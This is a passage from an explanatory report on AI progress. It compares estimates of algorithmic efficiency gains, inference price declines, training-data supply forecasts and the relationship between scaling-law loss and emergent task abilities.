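| Erdil and Besiroglu | Performance on ImageNet | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x | 8.4 months |
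| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability score, most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x | 4.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability score, most efficient models | 9x | 3x to 40x | 3.8 months |
| Scher | Capability already reached | not given | 16x to 60x | 2 to 3 months |

Over five years, the slowest rate in the table reduces the compute needed by a factor of 13, and the fastest by a factor of almost 800 million.

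### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from method. Both studies used ImageNet, but Hernandez and Brown measured a saving of 44x over seven years, while Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time of nine months implies about 650x over the same period. Hernandez and Brown's figure is for matching AlexNet's accuracy, which later researchers had little reason to pursue. Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical fit uses models at every level of accuracy. The interval around their estimate is wide enough to include the slower rate, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

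Studies also count different things as progress. Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, not later steps such as fine-tuning, and could not separate better algorithms from better training data. Catch-up estimates can be higher because later developers can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The small model's training compute then leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled.

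The estimated rate of improvement depends on which models are used, even within one study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates 6x a year for the models that set capability records and 9x for those that got the most capability out of their compute.

A more basic difficulty is that compute and algorithms improved together. When a 2023 model beats a 2018 model, it usually has both more compute and newer methods, and the analyst has to decide how much of the improvement came from each. In the capability-score method, that decision depends on k. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first Llama family implies a saving of 5x a year, Llama 2 implies 4x and Llama 3.1 implies 20x. Extra compute raised the score by less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the method attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. The researchers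 are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

### Innovations whose value grows with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual innovations behind the trend. Ho and colleagues had calculated that pretraining methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues replaced individual components of small language models with older versions and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss.

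Most changes were worth less than 2x, and common ways of adjusting the learning rate during training made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicts that a modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer appeared in 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9x. Adding published estimates for innovations that the experiments did not cover raises the total to about 76x, far short of 22,000x.

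They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and estimated that early Transformers need 352 times less compute than LSTMs at that scale.

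The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow equally fast. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from this correction at 3.7x for 2023, and the gain from everything else they included at 2.6x. The three factors multiply to about 3,360x, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

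This reconstruction extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. A budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is enough to train one several hundred times larger. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow their gap with Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the curves' slopes is 25% larger or smaller. The estimate of the total gain is less stable, since an earlier version of the paper put it at 6,930x.

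The gap between their total and that of Ho and colleagues is also larger than the 6.5x that Gundlach and colleagues report. They describe both totals as covering 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues' 22,000x covers only the nine years from 2014. Over nine years, Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.1x a year comes to about 800x, which leaves a gap of nearly 30x. Better data might explain part of this gap. Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for the link between compute and efficiency could cut the 22,000x by about a factor of ten. That would lower the yearly rate only from 3.0x to 2.4x, because the correction is spread over nine years.

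*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, attributes most of the progress to many incremental changes that accumulate, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues tested only some of the innovations up to 2023, so there may also have been many small improvements that they didn't test. But they did show that some well-known innovations yield less in combination than their separate results suggest. Ho and colleagues estimate the Transformer's gain at only 7.2x (interval 3.3x to 45.7x). Their formula gives the Transformer a fixed percentage advantage in loss. If that advantage actually grows with compute, the formula could attribute part of it to the passage of time, because compute was growing too.

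### An innovation worth 2x or 20x

An invented example shows how this affects a measured trend. Suppose a new method saves a factor of 2 in compute for a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 20 for one trained with 10²⁴. The saving grows 10x while compute grows 10,000x, so it is proportional to the fourth root of compute. Suppose also that the largest developers adopt the method at once, increase their compute 4x a year and invent nothing else.

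| Year | Compute of the newest model | Saving compared with the old method | Saving compared with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2x | none |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 4x | none |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 8x | none |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 16x | none |
| 6.6 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 20x | none |

An analyst who compares each new model with the old method will find that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, even though there was only one discovery. If the analyst uses the new method as the reference instead, they will find no progress after year 0. A university that always trains with 10²⁰ FLOP doubles its efficiency only once.

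The trend also depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grew 2x a year instead of 4x, the measured saving would double every four years, and if compute stopped growing, the saving would stop growing too.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in their extrapolated results. They considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary Transformers.

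On these figures, small developers gained much less from better algorithms than large ones. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a decade of algorithmic innovation may have improved efficiency by only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years. They also point out that a method that helps only at large scale is hard to recognise in a small experiment. A shortage of compute could therefore delay the discovery of such methods as well as their use.

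### What effective compute leaves out

Ho and colleagues multiplied their 22,000x gain in algorithmic efficiency by a millionfold growth in training compute and concluded that effective compute grew about 22 billion times between 2014 and 2023. Genewein and colleagues project future growth the same way. They multiply annual gains of 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from larger investment and 3x from better algorithms to get 11.25x a year, which they round down to 10x.

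Multiplying the growth factors describes the past correctly if each factor is right, but it misleads when a forecaster changes one factor and leaves the others alone. Suppose investment levels off and compute grows only with hardware, at 1.5x a year. If algorithms still improved 3x a year, effective compute would grow 4.5x a year, or about 1,800x over five years.

If instead no new innovations arrive and all algorithmic gains come from scale, as in the mixture-of-experts comparison, slower compute growth also means smaller algorithmic gains. The 63% annual algorithmic gain accompanied compute growth of 4.1x a year. With compute growing 1.5x a year, the same relationship gives a gain of 15% a year. Effective compute would then grow 1.7x a year, or about 15x over five years. This is an extreme case, since researchers will presumably keep finding innovations, but it shows how much a forecast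 of the effects of a compute slowdown depends on where the algorithmic gains come from.

Ho and colleagues saw a related problem with their own total. They did not observe a saving of even 10,000x anywhere in their data, and they warn that modern methods may not let a tiny model match a huge old one. An effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore means only that some reference method would need 10²⁶ real operations to do as well, if the fitted curves hold that far.

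### The price of a fixed capability

The prices developers publish for using their models give another view of efficiency. Developers usually charge per token, so the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. If the price per token falls 40% while the number of tokens doubles, the task costs 20% more.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying study, by Cottier and colleagues, found that prices fell 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which shares several researchers with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5x to 10x a year. Emberson and Roodman estimated in 2026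 that the cost of completing a task had fallen about 13x a year since 2023.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a far slower rate. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores to estimate how the price per token changed for models of equal capability. That price fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. An index that tracks each existing model's price fell only 7% a year, because developers seldom cut prices and instead release better models at similar prices.

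| Source | What the price buys | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a score | 9x to 900x |
| *The Price of Progress* | A given benchmark performance | 5x to 10x |
| Emberson and Roodman | A completed task | about 13x |
| Zhu | Tokens from models of equal capability | 1.7x (1.1x to 2.4x) |
| Zhu | A completed task | no fall established |

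A workload that costs $1 million to run today would cost about $78,000 in five years at Zhu's rate for tokens, and less than $3 at Emberson and Roodman's rate for tasks.

Emberson and Roodman also measured prices per task and found a steep fall, so the difference between tokens and tasks doesn't fully explain the gap. Most of the faster estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. But even the cheapest models in his data fell in price more slowly than those studies found, perhaps because he studied a later period.

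Zhu's data on completed tasks are weak evidence for or against Emberson and Roodman's result, and he says that his figures cannot test it. He had to apply token counts from July or August 2026 to earlier months, and his series include only 14 of the 87 models that marked the lowest cost in Emberson and Roodman's data.

The capability scale is another source of error. Zhu found signs that six of the benchmarks he used to anchor the scale had leaked into training data. Dropping them barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but it cut the estimated rate of price decline by more than half under two of his three methods. The rate depends on the distances between models on the scale as well as their order. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also relies on such distances, so its estimate of 6x a year could be sensitive to the same problem.

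Prices also depend on more than algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the breakdown from *The Price of Progress* for models whose weights anyone can download. Hardware contributes about 1.3x a year and algorithms about 3x. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the algorithmic part is 3.22x, with a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x. Raw prices can fall faster because of competition, and because developers spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for example by training a small model for longer than usual or distilling a large one.

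A buyer who always wants the most capable model may see costs rise even while every fixed task gets cheaper. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that inference costs per task have risen sharply as models complete longer tasks. For tasks that a model completes half the time, it estimates the cost at about 3% of what a human would charge, and finds that this share has not increased. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* partly attributes models' longer outputs to reinforcement learning, which lets them use more steps productively on harder problems.

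### Exponential by assumption

These estimates mostly assume that progress is exponential. In Ho and colleagues' main formula, the multipliers for parameters and data grow at constant rates, so fitting it gives a doubling time whether progress was smooth or came in three jumps. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month figure comes from converting a total saving into a rate, which is possible with any two points.

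Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress changed after a given year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 cutoff made a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards, but they say the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes. They also tried formulas in which algorithms change how steeply loss falls with scale, and some of these predicted held-out data almost as well as their main one. Their data are therefore not enough to determine whether algorithms improve at a constant rate or become more valuable as models grow.

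Price data don't favour a smooth exponential either. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares five curves for the prices of language models. An exponential fits best for mid-priced models, but other curves fit slightly better for the cheapest and most expensive ones. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when developers released new models. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although its uncertainty interval includes a modest decline.

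The evidence for large gains over the past decade is much stronger than the evidence for a steady rate. The studies of training efficiency report average rates rather than yearly changes, so they don't supply the volatility estimate that Farmer and Lafond's formula requires. Even if the rate stays constant, Ho and colleagues' interval for it implies that the compute needed to reach a given performance will fall by a factor of between 18 and about 10,000 over five years.

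Tadepalli shows how much can depend on the uncertainty about how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. He pooled four estimates of the rate, giving half the weight to the one derived from prices, and got 2.5x a year with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. He then used this result to model whether AI research could speed itself up indefinitely without more chips or more human researchers. This happened in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

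## Training data

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote and put on the web. Companies can build more chips, but people write new text at a fairly steady rate, so a dataset that keeps doubling must eventually contain all of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that datasets would contain all high-quality text in about 2024. Datasets reached the paper's estimate of the total supply almost exactly when predicted, but they kept growing because the usable supply was much larger than the estimate.

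### Three counts of tokens

A dataset's size is the number of distinct examples in it. Our World in Data (2026), which describes Epoch AI's figures, counts each example once, however often it is used in training. If a developer trains a model on the same 3 trillion tokens four times, the dataset's size is 3 trillion tokens, but the training compute depends on the 12 trillion tokens the model processes. The stock is all the text that a developer could use. Its size depends on whether private messages count and on how much poor writing a filter removes.

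### How fast datasets have grown

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), puts the average growth of training datasets at 2.5x a year. It gives no dates, saying only that datasets went from billions to trillions of data points in "recent years". At 2.5x a year, a thousandfold increase takes about seven and a half years. Epoch AI gives a faster rate for language models, based on datasets from 2010 to August 2025.

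| Source | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 version | To October 2022 | 1.7x | 15.8 months |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 version | 2010–2024 | 2.4x | 9.5 months |
| Bengio and colleagues | "Recent years" | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Epoch AI | List from 2010 to August 2025 | 3.7x | 6.4 months |

Epoch AI's rate is probably higher because researchers stopped publishing notable models trained on very small datasets. Eight of the models on its list from 2015 to 2018 used only about 930,000 tokens each. Without new models of that kind, the average dataset size rose faster than the maximum.

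The largest datasets grew more slowly. The dataset for OpenAI's GPT-3 had 0.37 trillion tokens in May 2020, and the one for Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 36 trillion in April 2025, a growth rate of 2.5x a year. But the dataset for Google's translation system GNMT already had 0.39 trillion in September 2016, and no language model on the list exceeded that for four years. Measured from GNMT, growth is only 1.7x a year.

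These figures leave out one doubtful entry. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, at 150 trillion tokens, but lists the smaller model released the same day at only 23 trillion. Ending the series with the larger figure would raise the growth rate since GPT-3 to 3.2x a year.

Training data growth of about 2.5x a year fits reasonably well with the trend in compute. A developer who wants the best model for a given amount of compute increases data roughly in proportion to the square root of compute, so compute growth of 5x a year implies data growth of 2.2x a year.

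### The forecast for 2024

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of text, projected the size of the largest dataset, and forecast the year in which the two would be equal. They made one projection from past growth in datasets and another from expected growth in compute.

The 2022 paper "Will we run out of data?" estimated the stock of high-quality text from the makeup of the datasets developers were already using. About half of a typical dataset was web text that had passed some filter, such as upvotes from readers, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, code and news. The paper estimated how many books, scientific papers and public code repositories existed, and assumed that these would make up 30 to 50% of the largest possible dataset. This gave 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing by 4 to 5% a year. The largest dataset at the time had about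 2 trillion words.

In Epoch's summary, the projection from past growth reaches the limit in mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025, and the compute projection reaches it a few months earlier. Ordinary web text, including poor writing, would last until the 2030s or 2040s.

In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, already more than the central estimate of the stock. A year later, Qwen3's dataset had about 27 trillion words, well above the top of the range. The forecast was nearly right about when datasets would reach 9 trillion words, but wrong that developers would then have little data left to use.

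### What moved the date to 2028

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of training data at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Its median forecast is that developers will have used all of it by 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

Two findings from 2023 account for most of the change. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than books and papers do, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, these findings raise the old estimate of 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion.

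The revision also raised the estimated growth rate of datasets from 1.7x to 2.4x a year, which brings the date forward. Starting from 10 trillion tokens, a developer would take 6.4 years to reach 300 trillion at the old rate and 3.9 years at the new one.

Bengio and colleagues still use the older estimate, writing that the public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that datasets are approaching this limit. They cite the 2024 paper, but its estimate is far higher, and Llama 3's training data had passed 10 trillion tokens almost two years before they wrote.

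The 2028 date assumes that developers choose the best balance of model size and data for their compute. Many instead train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, on more data. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining. With five times the best number of tokens per parameter, the same compute uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much data, and the date moves to 2027. With 100 times the best number, it moves to 2025.

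### Working out the date

The basic calculation needs only a stock, a starting dataset and a growth rate:

years to the crossing = ln(stock / dataset) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If the stock is 300 trillion tokens and training datasets grow 2.5x a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion in April 2025, they would reach the size of the stock in August 2027. The stock is 8.3 times as large as Qwen3's dataset, and growing by that factor takes ln(8.3) / ln(2.5) = 2.3 years. With a stock of 600 trillion tokens, the date would be May 2028, nine months later. Doubling a stock of any size delays the date by one doubling time of the dataset.

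| Stock (tokens) | Growth of 1.7x a year | 2.5x a year | 3.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | April 2027 | June 2026 | February 2026 |
| 300 trillion | April 2029 | August 2027 | December 2026 |
| 600 trillion | August 2030 | May 2028 | June 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion | August 2031 | December 2028 | November 2027 |

Tenfold uncertainty about the stock makes the date uncertain by about two and a half years at the middle growth rate. The disagreement about growth matters roughly as much. New writing hardly affects the date, since web text grows only about 3% a year.

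The calculation also mixes two kinds of token count. The 300 trillion includes an allowance for repeated passes, but Qwen3's 36 trillion is meant to count only distinct tokens. Removing the allowance leaves 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens, which datasets growing 2.5x a year would reach between November 2025 and November 2026. Developers would then have to repeat text, which is a much milder problem than running out.

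Villalobos and colleagues estimate that after developers run out of new training data, they could keep improving models by training larger ones on the same amount of data. In their simple model, the gains level off at about what 100 times more compute would achieve with unlimited data.

### Repeating and filtering text

Repeating training data helps only up to a point, and the usual formulas don't account for this limit. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that standard scaling laws treat a repeated token like a fresh one. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula discounts repeats but still predicts that more passes over the data always help. In practice, according to *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), too many passes make the model fit its training text so closely that it predicts new text worse.

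In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how much a developer with plenty of compute could get out of a fixed dataset of 200 million tokens. With ordinary methods, both more passes over the data and larger models eventually made the results worse. They then increased weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual value, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Combining these methods gave an estimated best loss that the ordinary approach could match only with 5.17 times as much data.

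At 2.5x growth, a gain of that size would delay the crossing by about 21 months. This is the best evidence that compute can replace text, but Qwen3's dataset is 180,000 times as large as the one in the main experiment. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves predict that the advantage persists with more data, but nobody has published a test near that scale.

Better filters made ordinary web text usable, which accounted for the fivefold increase in the 2024 estimate. Further filtering is likely to help less, because choosing more carefully among text that has already passed a filter brings much smaller gains. Villalobos and colleagues cite one selection method that was worth about as much as 20% more data, or two to three months of growth.

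### Generated and purchased text

Language models can produce text in almost any quantity. By early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on such text can lose the rarer features of human writing, which makes its output more uniform.

Mixtures of human and generated text work better. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports which share of generated text, mixed with ordinary web text, gave the lowest loss. For web pages that a model had rewritten in a cleaner style, the best share was consistently about 30%. For generated textbook-style text, it was often below 5% in the smaller experiments and rose with scale. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) notes that successful systems typically kept generated text below 20% of the mixture and checked its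 quality.

With a 30% share, the same human text supports a dataset 1.4 times as large, which delays the crossing by about five months. A developer who had run out of human text might accept a larger share, since these experiments tested which mixture worked best while web text was still available.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were racing to secure high-quality text and sometimes paying for it. Licences mostly grant the right to use existing text, so they add little to the total supply. Developers could also pay people to write more, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

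The largest untouched source is private data. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens of it. Using all of it would delay the crossing by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate users' privacy. The data is also split between competing companies, so no single developer is likely to get all of it.

### Reinforcement learning environments

A reinforcement learning environment gives a model tasks and automatically checks the results. In programming, for example, it runs tests on the code the model writes. Each attempt produces new training data, as AlphaGo Zero's games against itself did, so the supply of data depends on compute and the number of good tasks.

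According to Bengio and colleagues, developers trained recent reasoning models on millions of verifiable chains of reasoning that the models had generated. This works where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder in creative writing or strategic planning, where errors can build up from one generation of models to the next. Some researchers are training separate models to act as judges, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still considered that approach largely theoretical.

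In the examples published so far, reinforcement learning has added to human text more than it has replaced it. DeepSeek, for example, built R1 from a model that had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use what it knows and to solve problems that no one has written up, but it teaches few facts about the world outside the training environment.

### A steady count of changing contents

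Dataset size looks quite regular by the standard that Farmer and Lafond applied to technology costs. The record size, based on the largest dataset on Epoch AI's list at the end of each year from 2019 to 2024 and Qwen3's dataset for 2025, grew 2.1x a year with a volatility of 0.42. The same calculation for training compute gave a volatility of 1.15. Including the doubtful entry for gpt-oss-120b raises the volatility of dataset size to 0.70.

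Some of this regularity comes from changes in what is counted, as it did with Moore's law. GNMT was trained on translations, GPT-3 on a mix of web pages and books, and later models on far more of the filtered web. Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 4, trained on 30 trillion tokens, as a model of both text and images. If developers had used only the kinds of text that Villalobos and colleagues counted as high-quality in 2022, growth in training data would probably have slowed sharply by 2025.

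Token counts don't reflect differences in quality, and there is no agreed unit of quality to correct for this. A token from a physics paper counts the same as one from an advertisement. For images and video, Villalobos and colleagues assume about 30 tokens per image or per second of film. An hour of video therefore counts as 108,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, whether it shows a lecture or an empty car park.

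The companies with the most compute have also stopped publishing how much data they train on. Epoch AI's list contains no closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic released after Google's PaLM 2 in May 2023. Even the size of GPT-4's dataset is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens for models of its class from their training compute, while Epoch AI now lists GPT-4 at 4.9 trillion. The trend since 2023 is therefore based mainly on models from Meta and Chinese developers. The list has no entries from 2026, the earliest year the revised forecast gives for text running out.

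## A model's loss and its scores on particular tasks

More compute, more data and better algorithms all lower a language model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. Developers can forecast a large model's loss well before they finish training it. Forecasting what the model will be able to do is much harder, because the same small fall in loss can leave one skill unchanged and turn another from nearly useless into reliable.

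### The formula for loss

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models followed a power law in compute, falling by about 11% with each tenfold increase. Some of the power laws they found held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that separates the effects of model size and data:

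L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to limited data. A and B set the size of these errors, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text isn't fully predictable. For example, many different names could follow the words "my sister's name is".

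The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies them to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which took roughly the same compute to train, and to an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
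| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Imaginary model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 |

The imaginary model would take 100 times Chinchilla's compute to train. That would halve the reducible part of the loss, from 0.25 to 0.12, but lower the total by only 6%. Small differences in loss can still matter a great deal. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.06 lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored about seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. DeepMind could not have predicted that gain from the formula alone.

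The value of E is less certain than the neat fit suggests. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they had reconstructed from Hoffmann and colleagues' charts, and got an irreducible loss of 1.82 instead of 1.69. The two fits predict fairly similar losses for models of the size that DeepMind trained, but Chinchilla's loss could still fall by 0.25 on the original fit and by only 0.16 on the new one.

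### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, describes a forecast of the model's final loss, made with a simpler version of the formula in which loss depends only on compute. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from the run. The final loss almost exactly matched the forecast.

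If training compute grows 5x a year, it takes 5.7 years to grow by a factor of 10,000. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives very wide intervals for forecasts that far ahead, even for fairly steady technologies. OpenAI had the advantage of controlling the experiment. It trained the small models with the same methods as the large one and tested them all on the same text, a collection of its own code kept out of the training data. But it published the forecast together with the result, so outsiders can't tell whether it had made similar forecasts that missed.

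OpenAI also tried to forecast how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. This time the small models used up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate in each group. Most of the predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI noted that larger models can occasionally do worse than smaller ones on a single problem.

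On another task, called hindsight neglect, anyone extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would fail. The task asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, regardless of whether they won. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 got nearly all the questions right.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had described this combination a year earlier, in 2022. They pointed out that developers can justify spending on a larger model because its loss is predictable, but can't know which abilities it will have. Their clearest example was three-digit addition. Loss fell smoothly as the GPT-3 models got larger, but versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

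### Sudden abilities and exact answers

Later in 2022, Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On MMLU, for instance, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than random guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did far better. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models, since those scores are flat.

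Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct one exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters or tokens separated its answer from the correct one, the scores improved gradually instead of jumping.

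If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the exact-match score rises from about 11% to about 60%.

| Accuracy per token | Exact answer of 10 tokens | Exact answer of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
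| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A model with 60% accuracy per token is more likely than not to get every question wrong on a 100-question test with ten-token answers. A researcher would record a score of zero and might conclude that the model lacked the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues used larger tests, they found that small models did get some of the arithmetic problems right.

Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility, so the two sides disagree less about the data than about what to call it. The reply could help forecasters, because there may be a smooth quantity to extrapolate even when the score jumps. But that works only if someone measures the quantity in small models and knows how it turns into the final score. Users still care mostly about the exact answer, since a bank has no use for a sum that is right in most of its digits, and a program with one wrong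 token may not run.

In 2024 Du and colleagues published evidence that scoring rules can't explain every jump in task scores. They trained models of several sizes on the same data and plotted the models' scores against loss instead of size. On some tasks the models stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. This happened under continuous scoring rules as well as all-or-nothing ones.

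### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Errors compounding over ten tokens also can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is often a single letter. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve well-known multiple-choice tests. They traced how a model's final score is calculated from the probability it assigns to the correct answer, and found that each step weakened the relationship with compute.

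This happens because a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 10% and one wrong option 8%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 30% and the same wrong option 35%, so it answers incorrectly even though the probability of the correct option has tripled, as a scaling law might have predicted.

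A forecaster therefore has to predict how probability will shift among a few particular wrong answers as models grow. The question's writer chose those answers, often because they look plausible, and their probabilities change much less regularly than the average loss. Averaging over thousands of questions removes some of this noise, but it doesn't help when the whole test uses the same kind of trap, as in the hindsight neglect test.

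### How many tasks follow a clean curve

Some researchers had reported that task scores follow clean trends when plotted against loss in the right way. In 2025 Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that only 39% closely fitted the expected line. On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse with scale, rose and fell, or had no visible trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup, such as measuring the loss on different text, could completely alter the trend.

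All three then worked on a method that assumes no particular curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast a language model's scores later in training from its scores so far and the probabilities it gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. They trained the network on the records of 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. In tests, they gave it the first 20% of a new run and it forecast the rest.

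Across 66 tasks, the network's predicted scores were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped logistic curve from average loss to score, was off by 3.56 points. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curve an unfair advantage by supplying the true future loss, so its errors came entirely from converting loss to score. Its errors were about four times as large on models with unfamiliar designs and sizes as on repeats of familiar runs.

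Average loss was generally a rather poor guide. On eight of the ten benchmarks for which Hu and colleagues list results, a version of the network given only past scores beat one also given the average token probability. The full network did better than both, so the useful information was in the individual tokens' probabilities, and averaging discarded it.

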